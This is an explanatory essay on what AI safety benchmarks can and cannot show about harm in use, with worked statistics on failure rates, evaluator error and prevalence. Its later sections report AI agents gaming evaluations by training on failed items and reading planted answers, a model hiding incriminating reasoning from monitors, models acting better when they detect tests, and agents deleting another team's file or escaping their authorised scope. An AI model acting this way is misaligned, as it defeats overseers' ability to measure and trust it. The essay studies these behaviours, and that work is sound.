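Two systems with the same 0.1% failure rate on a benchmark can fail in different ways. In the first, every prompt has a one in a thousand chance of getting an unsafe response on each independent attempt, so anyone who keeps retrying will eventually get one. In the second, one prompt in a thousand gets an unsafe response every time and the rest never do. Repeating a refused request is then pointless, but whoever finds the working prompt can post it online.

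Real systems fall somewhere in between. Kaur discusses a test from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which the company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, the model gave at least one response rated more harmful than a standard refusal, and for one of these it did so in about half of the samples. Anthropic counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful. V0.5 collected only one response per prompt from each system, so a prompt that draws a harmful response one time in a hundred would nearly always have counted as safe.

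Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures from a small test in which none occurred. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fit a line to the relationship between probability and rarity, and extend the line to a much larger number of queries.

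They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a count of zero failures gives no forecast at all. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model. In one set of experiments, 34% of the forecasts were too low, a more dangerous error than forecasting too high.

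### When the evaluator model is wrong

So far every response has had the correct label. In v0.5 the evaluator model flagged 4.8% of the 560,170 responses as unsafe. Vidgen and colleagues then had people check 660 flagged responses and 660 unflagged ones. The annotators judged 358 of the flagged responses unsafe, along with 88 of the unflagged ones. Weighting these results by the share of responses in each group gives a very different failure rate:

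| Evaluator model's label | Share of all responses | Unsafe according to annotators | Unsafe responses as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unsafe | 4.8% | 54.2% | 2.6% |
| Not flagged | 95.2% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| All responses | 100% | | About 15% |

By this calculation, the true failure rate is about three times the reported one, and the evaluator model missed roughly five in six unsafe responses.

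The 15% is only an illustration, because the sample wasn't random. The researchers took up to ten flagged responses from each combination of system and hazard category and matched them with unflagged ones. Each system contributed between 16 and 70 flagged responses, so the sample includes more responses from the less safe systems. The share of missed responses in the full set may well be lower than 13.3%.

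The 13.3% figure would have to be far lower to support the best grade, "low risk", which required a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Even if only 1% of the unflagged responses were unsafe, a chatbot with no flagged responses would be graded "low risk" with ten times as many unsafe responses as the grade allows. By the rule of three, people would have to label about 3,000 unflagged responses and find none unsafe to show that fewer than one in 1,000 are unsafe.

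Vidgen and colleagues considered the evaluator model accurate enough for v0.5. They put its accuracy on the full set at 85.6%, though the percentages they multiply give 85.1%. Accuracy is a poor guide when most responses are safe, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would be right 84.7% of the time on the same weighting.

There is a standard correction for an imperfect evaluator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI models that judge other models. It needs the evaluator's sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity, the share of acceptable responses it leaves alone:

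true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the evaluator flags 1.5% of the invented chatbot's responses and catches 80% of unsafe ones. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable responses, the corrected failure rate is about 1.3%. If it wrongly flags 1%, the corrected rate is 0.6%. At 2%, the formula gives a negative number because false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the tester saw. When the failure rate is this low, a difference of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate can change the corrected rate by a factor of two.

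*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the evaluator is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an evaluator model for AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. A 0% failure rate from such an evaluator puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data.

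For AILuminate v1.0, Ghosh and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms in order to have fewer misses. They think their evaluator probably reports more unsafe responses than there are, and they call evaluator error the largest source of error they have observed. Erring in this direction is better for anyone relying on a low score, but it makes the top grade hard to earn. An evaluator that wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable responses would keep a perfect chatbot from being graded "Excellent".

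### How rare a harm can a benchmark rule out?

In a preprint published in July 2026, Kaur asks how large a test must be before a clean result means something. Kaur derives the results for fixed benchmarks first, so they apply directly to tests like AILuminate. Kaur then extends them to the red teams mentioned in the preprint's title, which are groups of people who search a system for weaknesses and adapt their attacks as they go.

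The analysis compares two possibilities: either the system has some worrying failure rate p, or it has half that rate. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

For AdvBench and a worrying rate of 0.1%, this is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still put the probability of the worrying rate at 44%. At a worrying rate of 1% the multiplier is 0.07, and the probability falls to 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to reduce the odds by a chosen factor:

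| Reduction in the odds | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for harms that occur in 1% of responses but far too few for harms that occur in one in 10,000. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical maximum. Even that many could not show the weakest reduction in the table for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For those harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

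Which row to use depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it needs the last row. Kaur says a test that reaches its chosen threshold can "certify" a category of harm, but uses the word in a statistical sense that involves no independent body or statement of requirements.

Kaur is arguing against people who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and the table is a good answer to them. Kaur also finds that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm in question is common enough, but this claim needs more care. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the clean run is 1.4 times as strong. This doesn't reverse the asymmetry between passing and failing, because both results suggest that the true rate is below 1%. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times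 in 520 prompts.

Whether one failure is reassuring therefore depends on the question. A bank that wants to know how often its chatbot gives away too much about account security may be reassured by one failure in 520. But one confirmed failure is enough to show that a model can produce instructions for a nerve agent. Kaur makes the same distinction and finds that, when such failures are rare, a run with no failures is almost no evidence that the model can't produce them.

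For red teams, the number of attempts matters less than how well the attack separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's made-up examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, that is as much evidence that the system is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that one. When an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

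To use these formulas, a laboratory has to measure how often its red team succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratories report this rate. One team's rate may not apply to another team. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds can all significantly change what it finds.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the harm rates are assumed. The results also hold only for approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring method. The rate in the table is the rate at which the evaluator flags responses, so a weak evaluator makes every harm look rarer than it is. If it catches one unsafe response in five and raises no false alarms, a harm with a true rate of 0.1% shows up at 0.02%, and the number of prompts needed in the first row rises from 1,386 to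 nearly 7,000. If the model recognises the test and behaves better during it, a clean run is even weaker evidence. All of these bounds apply to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption connecting those prompts to what people really type, a clean run puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

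## How far is a failure rate from harm in use?

Even a perfectly measured failure rate is only the share of responses that fail. Harm happens later, to a particular person, and only if several other things happen too.

Suppose the invented chatbot with the 1.5% failure rate handles a million messages a month for a bank, and one message in 500 asks how to get into somebody else's account. That makes 2,000 such requests and 30 unsafe responses a month. If a filter stops 80% of these responses, six remain. If one in 20 of those leads to a theft, the bank can expect 0.3 thefts a month, or 3.6 a year. At $5,000 per theft, its expected loss is $18,000 a year.

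The benchmark supplies only one of these numbers. The bank has to get the others from its message logs, tests of its filter and guesswork about thieves. A model with a failure rate of 1% would cut the loss by a third. But if one message in 50 asked about other people's accounts, the loss would be ten times as high with the same model and score.

### Which risks the prompts cover

The calculation also leaves out every kind of harm the bank didn't think of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only predefined, known risks. Testing this way works for offensive language, which researchers understand well enough to write prompts about, but not for harmful behaviour that appears only when several AI agents interact in unexpected ways.

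Two thirds of the benchmarks did not state explicitly which risks they uncover, so a reader can't easily tell what a pass leaves out. AIR 2024 is one of the better documented. Its makers drew up their list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. When they compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, the most comprehensive covered 71% of the list's detailed categories. A benchmark that covered every category would still have tested only for risks that governments and companies had already written down.

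Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching the main AI and fairness conferences, along with preprints, for a broad set of keywords that included bias and privacy. They coded the papers in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the work. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find out what kinds of problems exist, but it does not produce a random sample. They say their counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements.

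They also found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single turns, meaning one prompt and one response. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for permission to publish their conversations. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn. The published log has 2,639,415 turns in 1,039,785 conversations, so about 61% of the turns came after the first turn of a conversation. A single-turn benchmark doesn't test how a model behaves in these later turns.

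### What counts as harm

Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks of all kinds, not just those for safety. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. A small OpenAI model screened the abstracts and left 522, from which 29 experts selected the final 445. The experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, including how it defined its subject, where its test items came from and what evidence supported its claims.

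Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. A bank would most want to see that comparison, because it bears directly on whether a score predicts behaviour in use.

The review has its own weaknesses. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Alignment benchmarks made up about 36 papers, or 8% of the total, so the review's percentages may not hold for safety tests.

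The finding most relevant to safety concerns contested concepts such as "harmlessness". One benchmark might count a rude joke as harmful while another counts only dangerous instructions. A model could then have a failure rate of 5% on one and 0.5% on the other, and both rates could be correct, but a bank could not use either to work out how many customers will be hurt.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers give a precise definition, state what it excludes and measure the parts of a composite concept separately. That would tell readers which harm a number refers to, though it wouldn't settle the disagreement. Yu and colleagues describe research in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did. If a benchmark labels each response by majority vote, its failure rate therefore depends partly on who the raters are.

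### How often people ask

Most benchmarks contain whatever number of prompts their makers chose for each hazard. Real users don't spread their requests so evenly. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's prompts that the model refuses, and prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. Multiplying prevalence by one minus the refusal rate gives an estimate of the share of all requests, harmful or not, that lead to an unsafe response of that kind.

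They applied the formula to 20 models, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalences from the log that Zhao and colleagues published. Here are the figures for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, with a second calculation that uses another log, ShareGPT:

| | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| 1 − refusal rate | 17.4% | 15.3% |
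| Prevalence in WildChat | 5.93% | 0.79% |
| Estimated frequency | 1.03% | 0.12% |
| Prevalence in ShareGPT | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Estimated frequency with ShareGPT | 0.014% | 0.009% |

The two refusal rates are almost the same, but with the WildChat prevalences, an unsafe response about sex is more than eight times as frequent as one about violence. Recalculation confirms these results, which come from the paper's appendix, and the prevalences match those in the log. In at least one version of the paper, a shorter table in the main text gives results for the two categories that don't match the other values in their rows. They do match if the two prevalences are swapped, so the appendix is the more reliable source.

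The ShareGPT calculation, which is not in the paper, uses prevalences that Zhao and colleagues published alongside their own. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people chose to share. With its prevalences, the estimate for sexual content falls from about one request in 100 to one in 7,000, and the gap between the categories almost disappears. So Yu and colleagues are right that prevalence can change what a benchmark score means, but their finding that sexual content is by far the more frequent problem depends on which log is used.

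Neither log represents the general public. Zhao and colleagues note that their service didn't require an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. Links to it also circulated on Reddit. People who share their conversations publicly have a reason to leave out the embarrassing ones. *ShareChat* (2025), which analyses conversations from five chatbot platforms, found that the platform with the highest average toxicity score had more than four times the average of the lowest. A company therefore can't safely use the prevalence measured on another company's chatbot.

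The measured rate of harmful requests also depends on the software that counts them. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on the user messages. One flagged 8.1% and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Manual checks suggested that most of the messages flagged by just one classifier were toxic, so either classifier alone would have missed many. In *ShareChat*, one classifier found higher toxicity rates in users' messages than in chatbots' responses on four of the five platforms, while the other found the opposite on four of the five.

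The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts in the same category, which may be badly wrong. A classifier for sexual content can flag a love scene in a novel, while a benchmark prompt may be for something far worse. AIR 2024 also counts only clear refusals toward the refusal rate, so the formula treats ambiguous responses as unsafe.

The formula can still be roughly checked against the WildChat log, because two of the 20 models are versions of GPT-3.5 that handled about 70% of its conversations. Adding up the formula's results for self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence gives 3.3% for one version and 3.8% for the other. A classifier flagged 5.2% of all chatbot responses in the log as toxic. These figures are closer than one might expect from such a crude method, but the prevalences came from the same log, and the classifier used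 a different standard from the benchmark.

Yu and colleagues say that their method preserves the ranking of the models. It does within a single category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence, but the ranking on the total can change. Meta's small Llama 3 8B ranks seventh of the 20 models on overall refusal rate, at 70.9%, while Claude 3 Opus ranks second, at 84.4%. Adding up the four categories in the same way gives 1.4% for Llama and 2.0% for Opus, which puts Llama third and Opus fifth. Llama refused more of the prompts about sex, which are by far the most common in this log. The order could change again with another log or a higher weight on violence.

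### How bad the outcome is

A failure rate gives every unsafe response the same weight. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely on pass/fail rates as their only or main measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. For the other 22, the authors or an AI model chose the levels, or the paper gives no reason for them. Such a scale may be good enough to sort responses, but it doesn't show whether a response rated 4 is twice as bad as one rated 2.

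To show how severity could enter the calculation, Yu and colleagues estimate how much a chatbot's copyright violations might cost a company in a year. They multiply five numbers:

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 3.65 million | An assumed 1,000 daily users with ten requests each |
| Share that try to obtain copyrighted text with a jailbreak | About 1% | How often the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts appear in WildChat, whatever their subject |
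| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% | A benchmark result for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Share that end in a legal claim | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Cost of a claim | $31,591 | The midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of 202 US damages awards |

Yu and colleagues round each number to a power of ten or the square root of a power of ten, which gives about $10,000 a year. Without rounding, the product is about $13,000. They call the calculation illustrative, and several of its steps are weak. The second step counts those seven prompts regardless of what the user wanted, because nobody knew how many of the requests concerned copyright. Several of the prompts were clearly written to get pornography. The fourth step assumes that every successful request is as likely to end in court as a takedown notice is, although copyright owners can't complain about private chats they never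 see.

The larger problem is in the last step, where the formula needs the average cost of a claim but uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to the cost of a typical claim. Awards within two standard deviations of that midpoint range from $345 to $2.9 million. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, a few huge awards pull the average up to about $400,000. The expected cost would then be around $165,000 a year, 13 times the unrounded estimate. The stated aim was to show typical conditions and not the worst case, which is reasonable, but a company that sets aside money for typical years won't have enough in a bad one.

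The same problem arises with other harms, and is often worse. A chatbot that helps a thousand people write insulting messages and one person make a nerve agent has given 1,001 unsafe responses, but nearly all the damage may come from the nerve agent. In that case, an average severity estimated from the insults would greatly understate the damage.

### Filters and people around the model

Most benchmarks test a model without the filters and human checks that surround it in a product. For AIR 2024, the testers ran two of Google's Gemini models with the adjustable safety filters set to block nothing. This makes sense for comparing models, but a company that leaves the filters on will get different results.

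The bank would have to test the model and the filter together, because the filter may stop a smaller share of this model's unsafe responses than it usually does. The bank's filter stopped 80% of unsafe responses, leaving six of 30. But suppose the model refuses the obvious requests, so that most of the 30 come from disguised ones. If the filter also misses many of these, it might stop only 20% of the 30, and 24 would get through.

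Harm also depends on what people do after an unsafe response. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's account may just be curious, or may already know the answer. A thief may lose interest, or a member of staff may notice an unusual transfer. We can therefore expect less harm than the number of unsafe responses suggests. But human checks can also fail, for example if reviewers approve whatever the chatbot writes because it is usually right.

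Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety margin from engineering, where designers multiply their estimates by a conservative factor to allow for what they don't know. They would treat the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and add a margin. This is prudent when the prompts are easier than what real users type. But when a benchmark contains only harmful requests, the failure rate per message in use will usually be far lower than the benchmark's. Their own formula turns Claude 3 Sonnet's 17.4% into 1%, so the unadjusted rate can't be a lower bound on how often users see such a response.

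Some safety engineers argue that AI accidents come from interactions between software, people and institutions, and that multiplying probabilities gives false assurance about such systems. Yu and colleagues reply that the nuclear and aviation industries face the same difficulty and still use these estimates, together with safety margins and other methods, to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. Their reply seems right for the bank. Its estimate of four thefts a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but writing the calculation down shows the bank that it needs to look at its message logs and test its filter against disguised requests.

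### How many people use it

Yu and colleagues also work through an example on adolescent mental health in which two models give below-standard responses at the same rate, 12.5%. The estimated burden of harm still differs about 14-fold between them, largely because one has far more users. This burden is calculated from estimated user numbers and assumptions about how much damage a poor response does, not from a count of teenagers who came to harm.

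The 14-fold difference matters to a regulator with a small staff, who should look at the popular model first because fixing it would help more people. But it gives a parent choosing between the two no reason to prefer the less popular one, because as far as the test can show, a conversation with either is equally likely to go wrong. A chatbot's total harm depends partly on how many people use it, so that total would fall if half the users left, even though the chatbot would be no safer for the rest.

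### When a comparison is enough

A defender of benchmarks can reply that they help a developer tell which of two versions of a model is safer, even without predicting harm. Many of the unknown numbers don't matter for that comparison. If the bank replaces only its model, the same customers send the same requests through the same filter. A new version that fails half as often on account theft should then cause about half as many thefts, even if the bank doesn't know whether that means two a year or 200.

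This works for one hazard at a time. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of prompts about account theft and 2% of those about fake investments, while the new one fails on 0.5% and 3%. With equal numbers of prompts, the overall failure rate falls from 2% to 1.75%. But if customers ask about fake investments ten times as often as account theft, the new version will give 39% more unsafe responses than the old one. If the new version fails less often in every category, total harm falls whatever the prevalences and severities, as long as they are the same for both versions. So a developer should check that no category got worse before relying on an improved overall score.

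Failures may differ in severity from one model to another. A more capable model can give better instructions when it fails, so fewer unsafe responses could still do more damage. Comparing failure rates is therefore more reliable between two minor updates than between models several years apart. The difference in rates also has to be larger than chance would produce. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

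The bank can compare two vendors' models in the same way if it tests both with its own system prompt and filter, because either would serve the same customers. But when two public chatbots have different users, the one with the lower failure rate may still cause more harm if more of its users are children or people in crisis.

Benchmarks are better suited to finding faults than to estimating harm in use. If a chatbot explains how to empty a neighbour's bank account, the developer knows there is a fault to fix without knowing how often users ask. Bean and colleagues recommend analysing the errors to see whether they come from the property being tested or from something else. For example, an evaluator model might flag a harmless answer because it repeats a violent phrase from the prompt. A list of confirmed faults is useful even when the percentage calculated from it predicts nothing. But the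 developer still needs estimates of prevalence and severity to decide which of 200 faults to fix first, or whether the chatbot is safe enough to release before the rest are fixed.

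## Can a score improve without the system becoming safer?

A developer who fixes the 200 faults that a benchmark found will get a better score on the next run, but customers benefit only if the repairs also work on inputs outside the test. The score can also improve without any repairs, because the model has become more capable overall, because it detects the test, or because somebody has changed what counts as a failure.

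### Training on the test

Suppose the developer of the invented bank chatbot takes the 30 prompts that drew unsafe responses, writes a refusal for each and trains the model on them. The failure rate on the benchmark falls from 1.5% to nearly zero. The model is safer if it has learned not to help people get into other people's accounts. But it may have learned only to refuse messages that contain "neighbour" and "bank account". A thief could then write "flatmate" and get the same unsafe answer as before, while a customer whose neighbour has paid her by mistake would get a refusal. AILuminate, which has no test for false refusals, would score both versions the same.

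Testing the chatbot on new prompts of the same kind would distinguish real improvement from memorisation. If it failed on 0.1% of the benchmark's prompts and on 1.4% of new ones, nearly all of its improvement would be memorisation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that analyse data. The public part of each dataset contains a shortcut that the held-out part lacks, so a much higher score on the public part is a sign of a false gain.

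AI agents already train on tests without anyone telling them to. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examines the records of agents that trained and tested models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 cheated most, with 24 instances between them. In 22 of these, the agent looked up which test items the model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them and ran the test again. OpenAI's models cheated much less, usually by repeating the same training with different random starting points and keeping the best score. These were tests of capability, but the same cheating would also raise scores on a list of harmful prompts.

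*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. AILuminate would reward the same habit, because it checks for disclaimers in specialised advice. Its developer, MLCommons, forbids training against the benchmark, but such training is hard to distinguish from ordinary safety training on the same hazards.

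Good behaviour on an old test and bad behaviour on a slightly different one would suggest this kind of tuning but would not prove it. In September 2026 Dean Valentine published a post titled *Astra and Fable still hack on simple variants of alignment evals from 2025*, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In one variant, a chess game, the agent could secretly consult a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues repeated it, Astra cheated in 90% of 20 games and Fable in 30%. But the prompt asked for a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no such agent can do by its own play. When the researchers changed that one sentence to ask about chess "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. The variant apparently measured how the models respond to an impossible request more than any gap in their training.

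### Scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested how far safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score, using the single weighted combination of ordinary benchmark results that best accounts for the differences between models. Results on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its safety score rise and present this as progress in safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

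When a safety score correlates highly with general capability, an improvement in the score can still be real. A more capable chatbot may be better at spotting a disguised request for somebody's password, and the bank has no reason to care where that skill came from. The correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether a company's safety work achieved anything, because the score would have risen without that work.

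The problem is worse for some benchmarks because they measure the wrong thing. Developers have used TruthfulQA as a test of honesty, but it asks questions that people often answer wrongly, so a model that learns more facts can improve its score while remaining just as willing to lie. *MASK*, a benchmark Scale AI made with the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, separates honesty from factual accuracy. The tester first finds out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else.

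Later results suggest that the 2024 pattern doesn't always hold. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading systems on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly behind Gemini on capability and first on safety. This comparison isn't a replication, because a correlation can be strong across dozens of models of all sizes and still be a poor predictor of how the best three rank.

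With agents, the relationship between capability and measured safety can reverse. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for NIST by Hamin and Edelman, describes an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than current ones on matched tasks, partly because they less often found the files that would have let them cheat. They also cheated less after finding such a file, so lack of skill is only part of the explanation. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0% cheating rate on a task about locating photographs is weak evidence that it wouldn't cheat if an answer key were in plain view.

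### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of it, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

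"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" describes how researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. The model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think they are being tested, so they could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the fall.

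A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it detects signs of a test and in 10% otherwise. If it detects those signs in 2% of test runs, its measured misbehavior rate is 9.8%. The measured rate falls to 8.1% if it detects them in 20.6% of test runs, and to 1.9% if it detects them in 90%. A customer whose requests never look like tests would see a rate of 10% in all three cases.

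OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office environments. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the system card (the developer's own safety report) also describes Astra as highly aware of evaluations and much harder to monitor than earlier models. Astra can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, which makes its awareness of evaluations harder to measure because researchers usually look for signs of it in that reasoning. Part of Astra's improvement may be real, but these findings don't show how much.

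CheatBench offers some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't always improve the score. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for the rest. An agent has to find the bait before it can suspect it, and finding it also gives the agent the opportunity to cheat, so the difference doesn't show that suspicion causes cheating or that it has no restraining effect. A fairer comparison would include only agents that had found the bait, and would treat each model and task separately.

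### What counts as cheating

Changing the scoring rule can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. One example comes from a measure of capability, not safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

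Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so counting cheating as failure puts the model's horizon below this task length, while the other two rules put it above.

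The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses that allow this into eight recurring patterns and argues that benchmark makers should design for security from the start.

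Tests that measure cheating have the same trouble with definitions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured cheating on programming tasks with hidden tests, AI judges, and checks for whether the agent had edited the test files. ImpossibleBench gives agents contradictory tests that no honest solution can pass. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the same four models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks and on at most 2% of EvilGenie's, so a company could truthfully report either a high or a low cheating rate for the same model.

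### Two rankings of cheating agents

In late 2026 two organisations published comparisons of how often leading agents cheat. One comparison, CheatBench from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. In one task the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image file points to another file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but reading the coordinates counts as cheating, even if the agent admits it afterwards. Most of the prompts don't forbid this. They describe a setting such as a competition or a job interview, and Phan and colleagues expect the agent to understand that it should do its own work.

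The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures cheating on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

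Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, published a selection of Gray Swan's results. The table sets them beside CheatBench's, including a version in which Phan and colleagues added the words "Don't cheat!" to the prompts for four models:

| Model | CheatBench | CheatBench with "Don't cheat!" | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | Not reported | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 13% (version 5.1) | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
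| GPT Astra | 47% (GPT-6) | 3% (GPT-6) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | Not reported | 50.9% |

Only Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 appear in the same version in both main columns. Both tests put Opus far ahead of the other two, and they disagree about which of those is worse. The larger disagreement concerns OpenAI. CheatBench puts GPT-6 Astra well behind Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol at 72%, close to the bottom. In its announcement, Gray Swan (2026) lists Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol with three Anthropic models as having the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. (The tracker gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, so at least one of the five did worse than a Google model.)

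OpenAI may have improved its models between versions, but the middle column suggests another explanation. Two words were enough to cut Astra's rate on CheatBench from 47% to 3%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated more than half the time. That looks much like Gray Swan's results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model that Gray Swan tested, describes the scenarios as offering a choice between honest work and "crossing a declared line". So Gray Swan mostly measures whether an agent respects a stated limit, while CheatBench mostly measures whether it respects one it has to infer. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew for *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that developers had made models "extremely rabid instruction followers". A company that can write down every rule should probably give more weight to Gray Swan's ranking, while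 one that gives an agent a vague assignment should pay attention to CheatBench's.

The tests also differ in how often an agent can succeed honestly. Beam never left its authorised scope in five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve honestly. When it could complete the exercise only by escaping, it escaped in four runs out of five. In several CheatBench tasks, honest success looks possible but the checker blocks it. For example, the jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces and accepts only a planted one, so an agent that counts correctly is told it is wrong. Cheating rates on such tasks describe agents that keep failing at honest work, and everyday rates may be much lower.

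A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Phan and colleagues ran six models in their makers' harnesses and in a general one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest average cheating rate of the six in Meta's harness, at 41.6%, and the highest in the general one, at 96.6%. The bank might choose a harness for unrelated reasons, and that choice could make the model the most or the least honest of the six.

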